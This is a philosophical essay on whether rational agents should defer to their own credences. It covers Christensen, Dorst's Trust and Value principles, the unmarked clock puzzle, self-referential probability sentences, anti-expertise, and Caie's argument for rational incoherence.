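In *Epistemic Self-Respect*, Christensen (2007) gives a counterexample to the claim that ideal rationality requires exact self-deference to one's present credences. Psychologists with a sophisticated way of measuring credences tell him that, like millions of other people, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. If they are right, his credence should be less than one in a million, because almost none of the people with that credence are the Messiah. Exact self-deference would require a credence of 0.0001, more than a hundred times as high.

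A coherent agent with perfect introspection could not be in this position, but Christensen doubts that an ideally rational agent would have perfect introspection. Agents can be wrong about their own credences, so an agent would need evidence that it is never wrong about them, and no such evidence could justify complete certainty. An agent that was completely certain would be overconfident even if it was always right. Christensen also rejects the Dutch book argument for present-tense self-deference. The bookmaker is sure of a profit only because he knows the agent's credence and the agent doesn't.

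Some kinds of disrespect for oneself are still irrational. Suppose Christensen has credence 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny and is 90 per cent sure that this is his credence. He also suspects himself of optimism, so his credence in sun, conditional on his credence being 0.8, is only 0.6. Coherence then requires his credence in sun to lie between 0.54 and 0.64, so his actual credence of 0.8 is incoherent.

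A smaller disagreement with oneself can be coherent. Lasonen-Aarnio describes Chandra, an election forecaster, who hears from a trustworthy angel that he slightly underrates candidates running for a second term. Chandra's credence that Obama will win is 0.8, and he is 90 per cent sure that his credence is 0.8. On the supposition that it is, his credence in a win is 0.875. He gives the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that his credence is 0.114, and on that supposition his credence in a win is 0.125. These figures are coherent because 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. For someone who has credence 0.8 and is 90 per cent sure of having it, any credence from about 0.78 to 0.89 on that supposition would be coherent. This range includes Chandra's 0.875 but not Christensen's 0.6.

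Christensen denies that this limit comes from anything special about the self, and concludes that "epistemic self-respect is just respect for the evidence". If his wife's credences about the weather were close to his own, and he had confident and accurate beliefs about hers, coherence would limit his disagreement with her in the same way, even if he didn't know that they agreed. The limit applies to a person's own credences because those always match themselves, and people usually know their own credences better than anyone else's.

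### Why complete deference rules out modesty

The doubts so far concern which credences an agent has. An agent can also be modest, meaning uncertain which credences its evidence supports, even if it knows exactly what it believes.

Kevin Dorst argues in *Evidence* that anyone who takes disagreement seriously must sometimes be modest, meaning uncertain whether the evidence supports their own credence. You look at two spoons and become fairly confident that the top one is longer. Your colleague Disa, who has the same evidence and judges it as well as you do, is less confident. If you were certain that the evidence supports your credence, you would conclude that she had misread it, and you would learn nothing about the spoons from her opinion. But her doubts should lower your confidence, so you should not have been certain.

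Modesty is incompatible with complete deference to the credences one's evidence supports. Let S be those credences, taken together as one function that gives a number for every claim. Let s be a particular function that, for all the agent knows, might be S. Complete deference requires

P(φ | S = s) = s(φ)

for every claim φ. Now let φ be the claim that S = s. On the left, the agent supposes that S = s and considers how likely it is that S = s, so the left side is 1. The right side must then be 1 as well:

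s(S = s) = 1.

The function s therefore assigns probability 1 to the claim that s is the function the evidence supports. The same reasoning applies to every function the agent thinks might be S. So an agent that defers completely must be sure that its evidence leaves no doubt about what the evidence supports, or in other words, that it ought not to be modest. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) traces this argument to Ned Hall, Lewis and Elga. The argument doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself, unlike the general proof that no agent can defer on every sentence.

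Deferring to one number at a time has the same problem. In an example from *Evidence*, you know that the evidence supports either your own credences or Imani's. Imani is certain that it supports hers, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. Exact deference requires you to have credence 0.5 that the evidence supports Imani's credences, on the supposition that 0.5 is the supported credence in that claim. But only you have credence 0.5 in the claim, so the supposition implies that the evidence supports your credences, and your credence in the claim on that supposition should be 0.

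### The unmarked clock

The conflict also appears in ordinary perception. Williamson, Christensen and Elga have all discussed a clock with an unmarked dial and a single hand that jumps between sixty positions, which we can number 0 to 59. At a glance you cannot distinguish neighbouring positions. If the hand is at n, your evidence supports credence ⅓ in each of n − 1, n and n + 1. You know this about your eyesight, and you consider whether the hand is at an even-numbered position.

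| Actual position | Positions the evidence leaves open | Supported credence in "even" | Is "even" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16, 17, 18 | ⅔ | No |
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | ⅓ | Yes |

The same alternation continues all the way round the dial. The evidence supports credence ⅔ in "even" exactly when the hand is at an odd position, so learning that it supports ⅔ refutes the claim:

P(even | S(even) = ⅔) = 0.

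The claim says nothing about anybody's credences, and the hand would be where it is if nobody looked.

Suppose the hand is at 17 and you believe just what your evidence supports. Your credence in "even" is ⅔. You also think there is a ⅓ chance that the hand is at 17, in which case the right credence is ⅔, and a ⅔ chance that it is at 16 or 18, in which case the right credence is ⅓. So you think your own credence is probably too high and certainly not too low. The average of the credences you think your evidence might support, weighted by their probabilities, is ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅔ × ⅓, or 4/9, but you remain at ⅔. This would look irrational in someone who suspected himself of optimism, yet you seem to be responding properly to what you saw.

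### New Reflection

Elga's solution is to change what the agent defers to. When you suppose that S = s, you suppose something that s itself may not be sure of. You should therefore adopt the opinion that s would have if it also had that information:

P(φ | S = s) = s(φ | S = s).

This principle, New Reflection, treats the supported credences as a guru in Elga's sense rather than as an expert. If φ is the claim that S = s, both sides equal 1, so the argument against modesty no longer works. The clock is not a counterexample either. Given that they are the supported ones, the credences supported at 17 assign probability 1 to the hand being at 17, and so do yours on the same supposition.

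Dorst and colleagues agree that New Reflection is necessary for deference but argue that it is not sufficient. The principle concerns only what the source would think once it had the extra information, and places almost no limit on what you may think of the opinions it actually has. Suppose that exactly one of two claims, a and b, is true, and that you think them equally likely. Whichever is true, the source gives it credence 0.2 and gives the false one 0.8. If the source learned that its credences were the ones to defer to, it could work out which claim was true, so New Reflection is satisfied. Now suppose you must bet on a or b, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. If you let the source choose, it will bet on the false claim and you will certainly lose 1, whereas you would break even on average by always betting on a.

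Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that this example is purely formal. The clock is a more natural one. Someone who glances at it and then bets on "even" or "odd" according to what her evidence supports will lose every time.

### Trust

A better principle has to allow modesty while ruling out sources like this one. Dorst's first proposal, Simple Trust, is threshold self-deference with S in place of R:

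P(φ | S(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t.

*Evidence* explains why "at least t" is safer than "exactly t". If the supported credence is either 0.5 or 1, learning that it is exactly 0.5 rules out 1, which can count against the claim. Learning that it is at least t rules out only lower values, so it should not count against a claim if supported credences tend to be higher for true claims than for false ones. In the Imani example, learning that the supported credence is at least 0.5 rules out neither possibility, so your credence stays at 0.5. If you learn that it is above 0.5, you know that the evidence supports Imani's credences, and your credence rises to 1. Simple Trust holds in both cases.

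The unmarked clock case violates Simple Trust because your credence in "even" is 0, supposing that the supported credence is at least ⅔. The tired doctor case also violates threshold self-deference if 0.9 is the highest credence she reaches. A person who knows she is overconfident in this way cannot trust her uncorrected credence.

Dorst and colleagues' central idea, Value, is that you defer to a source if, whatever decision you face, you expect to do at least as well by letting the source's credences decide as by choosing for yourself. The doctor fails this test too. Suppose a treatment benefits the patient by 20 if there is an embolism and harms the patient by 80 if there isn't, so it is worth giving only if the probability of an embolism is above 0.8. At 0.9 the doctor will give it, expecting a gain of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. But on her record the probability is 0.7, so the expected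 gain is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 80 = −10, and she would do better to withhold the treatment.

A modest source can pass the test. Suppose again that you think a and b equally likely, and that the source gives credence 0.9 to a if a is true and 0.8 to b if b is true. The source is never certain which is true, so it isn't certain which credences it should have. But it is always closer to the truth than you are, and you would want it to make any decision that depends on which is true. Under exact deference, you can't defer to this source, because supposing that its credence in a is 0.9 makes you certain of a, rather than 0.9 confident.

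Simple Trust does not guarantee Value. Dorst strengthened it to cover conditional credences and conjectured that the stronger version, Trust, was equivalent to Value in general. He proved this for sources whose possible credences all come from conditioning one prior on different evidence. He and his co-authors then found a counterexample with a different kind of source. It has three possibilities, and the source's credences depend on which is actual. A bet pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three cases.

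| | Credence in 1 | Credence in 2 | Credence in 3 | Estimated value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| Source, if 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Source, if 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Source, if 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The source will take the bet in every case, and you expect it to lose money. You still satisfy Trust, because the disagreement appears only in the estimate of the payoff, not in any single claim, even a conditional one.

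The remedy is to apply the same idea to estimates of any quantity, such as the payoff of a bet. Total Trust requires that, for every quantity X and number t, if you suppose that the source's estimate of X is at least t, then your own estimate of X is also at least t. The example violates this requirement at t = 0.3. You already know that the source's estimate is at least 0.3, so supposing it leaves your estimate at −0.26.

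Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent when there are finitely many possibilities. To see that Value implies Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails. Then for some X and t, your estimate of X is below t given that the source's estimate is at least t. Now consider a choice between X and a fixed sum slightly less than t. If the sum is close enough to t, the source will choose X exactly when its estimate is at least t, and in those cases you expect X to be worth less than the sum. In all other cases the source takes the sum anyway. You would do better to take the sum without consulting the source, so Value fails. The proof of the converse starts from a decision you wouldn't hand over to the source and constructs a quantity for which Total Trust fails.

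Simple Trust has a related justification based on accuracy. Benjamin Levinstein proved that you satisfy Simple Trust for a claim exactly when you expect the source to be at least as accurate as you are about that claim, on every measure in a standard class that includes squared error. Total Trust corresponds to expecting the same of the source's estimates of quantities.

I. J. Good argued that you should never refuse free evidence before making a decision. Dorst argues in *Evidence* that this holds only if your evidence satisfies Trust. The clock shows what can happen when it doesn't. Before you look, a bet on "even" at even odds has an expected value of zero. But you can work out beforehand that if you look and then bet as your evidence supports, you will lose. You would therefore pay not to look, even though looking would help you with most other questions about the time. If evidence must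 always satisfy Trust, the clock cannot work as described.

### Replies in defence of stronger deference

Those who want a stronger principle than Total Trust can object that it permits expected betting losses. Suppose the modest source gives credence 0.9 to a if a is true and 0.8 to b if b is true. Today you think a and b equally likely, and you sell a bookmaker a ticket that pays £1 if a is true for your fair price of 50p. Tomorrow you will adopt the source's credences and buy the ticket back at your new fair price, which is 90p if a is true and 20p if it is false. You will lose 40p or gain 30p, an average loss of 5p. You expect to lose because your expected credence in a tomorrow is 0.55, while your credence today is 0.5. Exact deference would forbid this mismatch. Dorst and colleagues report that Williamson found expected losses of this kind and that Nilanjan Das extended the result to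 sure losses.

They reply that the bookmaker isn't offering the agent the same deal in each case, because the repurchase price depends on which claim is true. An agent that satisfies Value cannot expect to lose if the terms of each bet are fixed in advance and the agent may always decline. They are inclined to conclude that losses from variable prices don't show irrationality, but say the question needs more discussion.

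Other defenders of strong deference reject modesty. Michael Titelbaum, Declan Smithies and Bernhard Salow, whom Dorst calls mergers, hold that a rational agent is certain of what it ought to think. This lets them keep exact deference without contradiction, but they must explain why Disa's doubts about the spoons should affect anyone who has read the evidence correctly. They also face a version of Christensen's objection to perfect introspection, since it is hard to see what could justify complete certainty that one has weighed the evidence properly.

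McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, instead disputes how Christensen and Elga use the clock. Random errors scatter in different directions, while systematic errors follow a pattern that an agent could learn and correct. McCutcheon holds that ideal agents are subject only to random error, and that the objections based on the clock leave this out.

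Whether exact deference holds depends on the kind of error, as a variant of the clock shows. Suppose that when the hand is at n, it appears to be at n − 1, n or n + 1 with equal probability, and you know where it appears to be. If it appears to be at 17, you should again give credence ⅓ to each of 16, 17 and 18, and so ⅔ to "even". But now the hand can appear to be at 17 when it is at 16 or 18. Over many glances in which your evidence supports ⅔ for "even", the hand will be at an even position two thirds of the time, so P(even | S(even) = ⅔) = ⅔ and exact deference holds.

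In this variant you are uncertain only about the hand's real position, and you are certain how it looks to you. Williamson would deny that you can be certain of that. Christensen reports Williamson's argument that neighbouring states of mind can be as hard to tell apart as neighbouring positions on a dial, so someone whose credence is 0.2000000001 should not be certain that it isn't 0.2. If the same is true of appearances, then when the hand appears to you to be at 17, you can't rule out that it appears to be at 16 or 18, and the original puzzle returns with apparent positions in place of real ones.

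## Sentences for which the update reverses

How much the clock example proves depends on how much an observer can know about the way things look to her, which is disputed. A counterexample to self-deference from logic avoids this dispute. In a language that can express elementary arithmetic and an agent's own probabilities, there is a sentence G that is true exactly when R(G), the agent's reported probability for G, is below ½. Anyone who learns that R(G) is ½ or higher can therefore conclude that G is false, and anyone who learns that it is lower can conclude that G is true.

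### How to build G

In English, we could write "This sentence has a reported probability below ½." A formal language has no phrase "this sentence" and can refer to a sentence only by its code number. We can't write a sentence's own code into it, because that would change the sentence and therefore its code. Instead, we write a sentence that describes a calculation whose result is that sentence's code.

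Formulas with a blank in them have code numbers too. Suppose that the formula "x is even" has the code 1,204. If we fill its blank with its own code, we get the sentence "1,204 is even", which has a different code. Let d(x) be the code of the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number x with the number x. Finding d(x) takes only mechanical steps, so the language of arithmetic can describe the calculation. Next, take the formula

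"The reported probability of the sentence with code d(x) is below ½."

This formula has some code k. Fill its blank with k, and call the result G:

"The reported probability of the sentence with code d(k) is below ½."

By definition, d(k) is the code of the sentence we get by filling the blank in formula number k with k. That sentence is G. So G is true exactly when R(G) is below ½.

The same steps work for any formula with one blank, yielding a sentence that is provably equivalent to the formula with the blank filled by that sentence's own code. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, notes that the lemma holds in any language that treats probability as a predicate of sentences and includes the usual axioms of arithmetic. Such a language already contains G.

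A coherent agent is certain that G is equivalent to "R(G) is below ½", because the equivalence is a theorem. The agent's credence in G must therefore equal its credence that R(G) is below ½.

### Reversal and overshoot

Suppose the agent considers what to believe about G if its reported probability is 0.51. On that supposition G is false, so

P(G | R(G) = 0.51) = 0.

On the supposition that the report is 0.49, G is true, so

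P(G | R(G) = 0.49) = 1.

Exact self-deference would require conditional credences of 0.51 and 0.49. For G, it is wrong by at least ½ whatever probability p is reported. The correct conditional credence is 1 if p is below ½, and 0 if p is ½ or more.

Self-reference doesn't always reverse the update. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "R(H) is at least ½", a truth-teller like "This sentence is true". A high report for H shows that H is true and a low report shows that it is false, so the update goes in the expected direction but too far.

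| Reported probability | Credence in an ordinary sentence, with exact self-deference | Credence in G | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |

An agent can defer exactly on H if it is sure that its report will be either 0 or 1, because each of those reports would be correct. These are the two fixed points of H, the probabilities that remain correct given their own effect on the claim, but there is no logical reason to prefer either one. G has no fixed point.

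### No coherent agent can defer on every sentence

Threshold self-deference, which requires P(φ | R(φ) ≥ t) ≥ t, fails even though it allows a report to be too low. Suppose the agent is coherent and is certain that its reports are coherent, so R(G) and R(not-G) sum to 1. The agent's credence in not-G is either positive or zero.

- If P(not-G) is positive, then so is the probability that R(G) is at least ½, because the two sentences are equivalent. The requirement therefore applies to G at t = ½, where it demands P(G | R(G) ≥ ½) ≥ ½. But G is false whenever R(G) is at least ½, so this conditional credence is 0.
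- If P(not-G) is zero, the agent is certain of G. It is then certain that R(G) is below ½, and so that R(not-G) is above ½. The requirement for not-G at t = ½ demands P(not-G | R(not-G) ≥ ½) ≥ ½. Since the agent is already certain of the condition, this conditional credence is just P(not-G), which is 0.

Every coherent agent therefore violates the requirement for G or for not-G, and most violate it for both. If P(G) is positive and only finitely many reports are possible, let t be the lowest possible value of R(not-G) above ½. If R(not-G) is at least t, then G is true, so on that supposition the agent's credence in not-G drops to 0. For example, an agent that thinks R(G) is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8 violates the requirement for G at t = 0.8 and for not-G at t = 0.7.

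The proof assumes that R is coherent. Without this assumption, a procedure could output 0 for every sentence, including both G and not-G, and meet every threshold because its outputs are never too high. The assumption is mild, though, because the proof only needs the reports for one pair of sentences to sum to 1.

Total Trust, the strengthened principle that Dorst and colleagues defend, includes every instance of threshold self-deference, so it fails as well. The procedure also fails their test of handing over decisions. If it bets at even odds according to R(G), it backs G when R(G) is above ½ and not-G when R(G) is below ½, and it loses in either case.

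Cieśliński and colleagues prove a related result for exact self-deference as an axiom about present credences. Their sentence λ is equivalent to "the probability of λ is below 1". If the agent gave positive probability to its credence in λ being 1, the axiom would require it to be certain of λ conditional on that credence being 1, even though λ is false in that case. So the agent must give probability 0 to its credence in λ being 1. Since λ is false exactly when that credence is 1, the agent must give probability 1 to λ. The theory has now proved that the agent's credence in λ is 1. Under the theory's Necessitation rule, the agent is certain of whatever the theory proves, so it must be certain that its credence in λ is 1. This contradicts the earlier result that it gives this probability 0. Without Necessitation, the agent could avoid contradiction by being wrong about itself, with credence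 1 in λ and certainty that its credence is lower.

Cieśliński and colleagues think the result also counts against van Fraassen's principle about future credences, since an agent that learns nothing overnight may have the same credences tomorrow. The threshold proof supports their view more directly because it doesn't depend on when the procedure produces R(G). We can build G from tomorrow's number and repeat every step.

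This is consistent with the proof that a student must defer to a teacher who began with the student's credences and conditioned on a true finding. That proof assumes that the student knows which number each finding would produce. Let G be true exactly when the teacher's number for G is below ½, and suppose some finding would bring that number to p. Given that finding, the student is certain that the number is p, so her credence in G is 1 if p is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The teacher's number is supposed to equal this credence, but no value of p does. A coherent student therefore cannot be certain that the teacher will treat G in the way the proof assumes.

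### No credence in G for an agent that knows its own mind

So far the agent has been able to have a credence in G, but only by violating a rule about deference. If R(G) is its present credence in G and it has perfect introspection, it cannot have a credence in G at all.

- If r is below ½, the agent is certain that R(G) is below ½. It is therefore certain of G, so r is 1.
- If r is ½ or more, the agent is certain that R(G) is not below ½. It is therefore certain that G is false, so r is 0.

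Either way r contradicts the assumption about it. A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about work by Paul Christiano, uses the two extreme cases to explain why an agent that reasons about its own probabilities cannot simply assign every sentence 0 or 1. (The post itself discusses a variant of G with 30 per cent in place of ½.)

The proof requires the agent to know only whether its credence in G is below ½, but no coherent agent can give the correct answer a credence above ½. Coherence requires the agent's credence in G to equal its credence that R(G) is below ½. An agent whose credence in G is 0.4 must therefore be 60 per cent confident that its credence is not below ½, although it is. An agent at 0.7 must be 70 per cent confident, wrongly, that its credence is below ½.

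According to Campbell-Moore, the philosopher Michael Caie used this clash in 2013 as an initial argument against the view that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. One could equally reject the assumption about introspection, as Christensen and Roush already do for reasons unrelated to self-reference. Their reasons support some doubt about one's own credences, but they don't obviously support being 60 per cent confident that one's credence is at least ½ when it is 0.4.

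### New Reflection applied to G

New Reflection, the principle that one should adopt the opinion a source would have if it knew that it was the source, has no difficulty with G. Let ρ be a complete set of probabilities that the procedure might report, and suppose that ρ(G) is 0.51. New Reflection requires

P(G | R = ρ) = ρ(G | R = ρ).

On the left side, the agent supposes that its reports are those in ρ. R(G) is then 0.51, so G is false and the agent's credence in G is 0. The right side conditions ρ on the same supposition, and if ρ is coherent, it also assigns 0 to G. If ρ(G) is 0.49 instead, both sides are 1.

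New Reflection therefore supports the reversal, which is surely correct, because an agent that knew the report was 0.51 and still thought G more likely than not would be ignoring a proof. But the principle doesn't help an agent find out whether its reports about G are any good. The formal example that Dorst and colleagues use against New Reflection has the same structure, since each of its two claims is true exactly when the source's credence in it is below ½.

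### Reversals without self-reference

The clock claim also satisfies this equivalence, since the hand is at an even position exactly when the evidence supports a credence below ½ in that claim. A reversal therefore requires only a link between the claim and the probability, which can come from facts about the world rather than from a sentence that refers to itself. For example, a student may work hard only if she expects to fail. If her expectation determines whether she passes, "I will pass" is true when she has a low credence in it and false when she has a high one.

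Philosophers use the term "anti-expert" for someone whose beliefs about a claim are reliably wrong. Earl Conee (1982) imagined a neurologist studying a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in that state. After watching many trials, she is convinced that the device works. Then someone uses it on her. If she believes that her brain is in the state, she has excellent evidence that it isn't, and if she doesn't believe it, she has excellent evidence that it is.

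Raleigh reports in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* that Conee advises suspending judgement. The neurologist can then notice that she doesn't believe the claim, and she already accepts that if she doesn't believe it, it is true. The claim follows in one step, but Conee thinks she may decline to infer it. Roy Sorensen (1987) objected that this sets the standard of rationality too low. He also thought an ideally rational and attentive person who believes both premises will draw the conclusion automatically.

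Whether suspending judgement could help depends on how strong the anti-expertise is. Raleigh notes a weaker condition, under which a claim is false if you believe it and true if you disbelieve it, so someone who does neither has no difficulty. With credences, a similar claim might be false if your credence is above 0.6 and true if it is below 0.4, so a credence in between could be correct. G has no such middle range, so an agent that suspends judgement by having a credence of exactly ½ makes G false.

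Sorensen advised people to refuse to believe that they are anti-experts of the strong kind, however good the evidence. He compared the belief to "It's raining and I don't believe that it's raining", which can be true, but not while you believe it. He called such claims blindspots. If a brain scanner with an excellent record seems to show that you are in this position, it is more rational to conclude that the scanner is broken or that you are hallucinating the rain. Evidence may raise your confidence that you are an anti-expert from very low to somewhat less low, but not enough for you to believe it.

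This advice works only when there is evidence to reject. In a case Raleigh constructs, Selma can discover her predicament by thought alone, so she has no scanner evidence to reject. She considers judging "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything she is thinking at that moment. If she makes the judgement, the state she refers to includes that judgement, and she is in it, so the judgement is false. If she doesn't make it, she is not in the state she would have been in, so the proposition she would have believed is true. G raises the same problem for Sorensen, because a coherent agent cannot reject a theorem of arithmetic.

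Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish news that a faculty is unreliable, meaning it tracks the truth poorly, from news that it is anti-reliable, meaning it tends to be wrong. They argue that the two call for very different responses. Christensen recounts their example of Professor X, a geologist who studies the record of a Professor Z, concludes that Z is an anti-expert about geology, and then discovers that she is Z. Egan and Elga advise her to change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert, since the record is evidence that those opinions are mistaken.

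If half of the claims to which the agent gave credence 0.9 were true, her record is uninformative and she should move to ½. If only 20 per cent were true, her record is informative and she should move to 0.2. Moving from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces her average squared error from 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65 to 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

Egan and Elga also prove limits on how mistaken people can reasonably think they are. A simple limit is easy to derive. A coherent agent that knows its credence in φ is p expects a squared error of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is never more than ¼, the error from assigning ½ to everything. Professor X can therefore believe that her past opinions had an average error of 0.65, but she cannot coherently expect the same of her present opinions if she knows what they are.

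Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, denies that the restriction holds for real people and describes cases in which people become more rational by thinking they are anti-experts. People often have opinions they cannot change at will. For example, someone who cannot help feeling confident in her hunches about horses can still admit that those hunches are usually wrong and stop betting on them.

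Egan and Elga's advice works for geology because the rocks stay the same when Professor X changes her mind. Whether it works for G depends on which number R(G) is. If R(G) is the number the procedure printed at noon, and that number was 0.51, the agent can conclude at one o'clock that G is false, and nothing it believes afterwards will change that. But if R(G) is the credence the agent ends up with, the agent cannot stop being an anti-expert about G by changing its opinion, because moving to 0 makes G true, and moving to 1 in response makes it false again.

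### Recognising reversing sentences in advance

A natural response is to keep self-deference for ordinary sentences and exempt those for which the update reverses. Van Fraassen did something like this when he restricted his principle to a fixed set of propositions. In decision theory, *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) proposes a principle of acyclicity to block paradoxical reasoning in which an agent's choice refers back to itself. A similar rule for belief would forbid an agent to use R(φ) as evidence about φ when the truth of φ depends on R(φ).

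One way to enforce such a rule is to design a language in which nobody can write G. Campbell-Moore describes two designs. The first is a hierarchy of languages, in which the lowest has no terms for probability, the next can express probabilities of sentences in the lowest, and so on. The second treats "the probability is at least 0.6 that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, so the diagonal lemma has no predicate to apply to. Both exclude G, but they also exclude many harmless sentences, because neither can easily express general statements about all of someone's credences. Campbell-Moore's example is "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", which means that Annie is certain there is some claim that Billy is neither certain is true nor certain is false.

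Whether a sentence reverses can depend on facts that nobody could learn by inspecting it. This prevents us from taking the better approach of allowing all these sentences and picking out the reversing ones by inspection. Saul Kripke made the same point about truth in 1975. In a passage Campbell-Moore quotes, he observes that most ordinary assertions about truth could be paradoxical if the facts were unfavourable enough, and concludes that "it would be fruitless to look for an intrinsic criterion" for those that are.

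Campbell-Moore gives a parallel case for credence. Smith, one of several candidates for Prime Minister, remarks while campaigning that he doesn't have high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says today. He means to insult a rival he expects to win. But Smith himself will win, so the remark is about his own statements, including this one. If he has low credence in everything else he says today, the remark is true exactly when he doesn't have high credence in it. If he has high credence in even one of his other statements, the remark is false. So whether it reverses depends on the election result and on what else Smith says and believes, which neither he nor his audience can learn from the wording.

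Even an agent that knew all the empirical facts could not always tell which sentences reverse. For any statement A of pure arithmetic, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence K that is equivalent to "A is true, or R(K) is below ½". If A is true, K is true whatever the value of R(K). If A is false, K is true exactly when R(K) is below ½, so it reverses. A general test for reversing sentences would therefore decide every statement of arithmetic, which no computer program can do. Partial tests are possible, and an agent can learn to recognise G. But it cannot exempt exactly the sentences that reverse, and some of those it treats as ordinary may reverse.

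### When a sentence might be reversing

An agent that cannot tell whether φ is reversing can still assign a probability to the possibility. Suppose that it gives a 10 per cent chance to φ being true exactly when R(φ) is below ½. Otherwise φ is an ordinary sentence on which the agent would defer exactly. Suppose also that these chances are independent of the report, so that learning the number doesn't make a reversal any more or less likely. A report of 0.8 then supports a credence of

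0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72,

because φ is false if it reverses. A report of 0.4 supports

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46,

because φ is true if it reverses.

In this example, the credence that a report supports always differs from the report by between 0.05 and 0.1. A small suspicion of reversal therefore produces only a small gap, whereas for G itself the gap is never less than ½. More strangely, when reports are near ½, the agent can have reason to be more confident of φ after a lower report. A report of 0.49 supports a credence of 0.541, while a report of 0.51 supports only 0.459.

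Independence is a strong assumption. A procedure that has difficulty with reversing sentences might often give them probabilities close to ½. Suppose it reports between 0.45 and 0.55 for half of reversing sentences but only 5 per cent of ordinary ones. By Bayes' rule, a report in that range raises the chance of a reversal from 10 per cent to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53 per cent. A report of 0.52 then supports a credence of about 0.25, and a report of 0.48 supports about 0.75.

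These calculations assume that the agent looks at its report after producing it. The possible reversal might instead depend on the credence the agent finally adopts. Suppose that its ordinary evidence supports 0.8, and that there is again an independent 10 per cent chance that φ is true exactly when the final credence is below ½. If the agent adopts 0.72, which is above ½, a reversal would make φ false. The correct credence is then still 0.72, so 0.72 is a fixed point. If the ordinary evidence supports 0.4, 0.46 is also a fixed point. The difficulty returns when the evidence is nearly balanced. If it supports ½, adopting any credence of ½ or more makes 0.45 correct, and adopting any lower one makes 0.55 correct. With a 10 per cent chance of reversal, the agent has no fixed point whenever its ordinary evidence supports a number from 4/9 up to, but not including, 5/9.

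## Keeping exact self-knowledge and revising the probability rules

Coherence and perfect introspection conflict over G, and Michael Caie gives up coherence in "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013). He argues that a rational agent that knows its own credences will sometimes violate the laws of probability.

One reason to keep introspection is that an agent seems well placed to know something as simple as whether its credence in G is below ½. Another is that the betting argument for deferring to one's later credences may depend on it. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine the objection that this argument works only for agents who are certain of their own credences. They conclude that resolving the dispute depends on whether we can count on agents without that certainty to act on the credences they have.

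### Caie's accuracy argument

Arguments from accuracy usually defend coherence. If we measure error by adding up an agent's squared errors on several sentences, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a smaller total error, whatever the facts are. For example, credences of ½ in G and 1 in not-G are incoherent because they add up to 1½. Their total error is 1.25 if G is true and 0.25 if G is false. The coherent credences ¼ and ¾ have smaller errors in both cases, 1.125 and 0.125.

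Caie objects that this comparison includes situations that cannot arise. An agent with credence ¼ in G makes G true, so it can never have the error of 0.125. He thinks an agent should judge each set of credences only by the error it would have if it adopted them. The last column gives that error:

| Credence in G | Credence in not-G | Error if G is true | Error if G is false | Error on adopting the pair |
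|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ½ | ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ¼ | ¾ | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first pair, ½ in G and full confidence in not-G, has the lowest possible total error. If the credence in G is ½ or more, G is false and the error on G is at least ¼. If the credence is lower, G is true and the error on G is more than ¼. The error on G is therefore smallest at a credence of exactly ½. Not-G is then true, so full confidence in it adds no error and the total is ¼. A coherent agent's error on not-G always equals its error on G, so its total is at least ½.

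The gap grows if we also count the agent's credences in "R(G) is below ½" and "R(G) is at least ½". An agent with perfect introspection makes no error about these, so its total stays at 0.25. A coherent agent has to give them the same credences as G and not-G, so its best total rises to 1.

The argument doesn't need a formal language. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice can't fake her level of confidence, so she will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be is below ½. By Caie's standard, she should have credence ½ that she will be promoted and credence 1 that she won't. Caie argues that the Dutch book argument and a related argument from calibration need the same correction. Once corrected, he argues, none of the three arguments requires coherence.

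On ordinary sentences, Caie's agent is like any other agent with perfect introspection, and self-deference changes nothing. Its credence in G is ½, and it is certain of this. But "G and R(G) is ½" is a contradiction, so the accurate credence in it is 0. Dividing that by the agent's credence of 1 that R(G) is ½ gives P(G | R(G) = ½) = 0. Exact self-deference requires ½, so it fails even though the agent is only supposing something it was already certain of.

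This makes it hard to see a credence of ½ as an opinion about G. The agent is certain that G is false and would be foolish to pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if G is true. It stays at ½ only because a lower credence would make G true and a higher one would be further from the truth.

### Campbell-Moore's reply

In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence? A Reply to Michael Caie" (2015), Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's premise that an agent should judge credences only by the error they would have if adopted. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, she argues that this standard conflicts with Dutch book considerations, depends on how we measure error, and leads to failures of introspection. The last objection is the most damaging, because Caie's agent gave up coherence to keep introspection.

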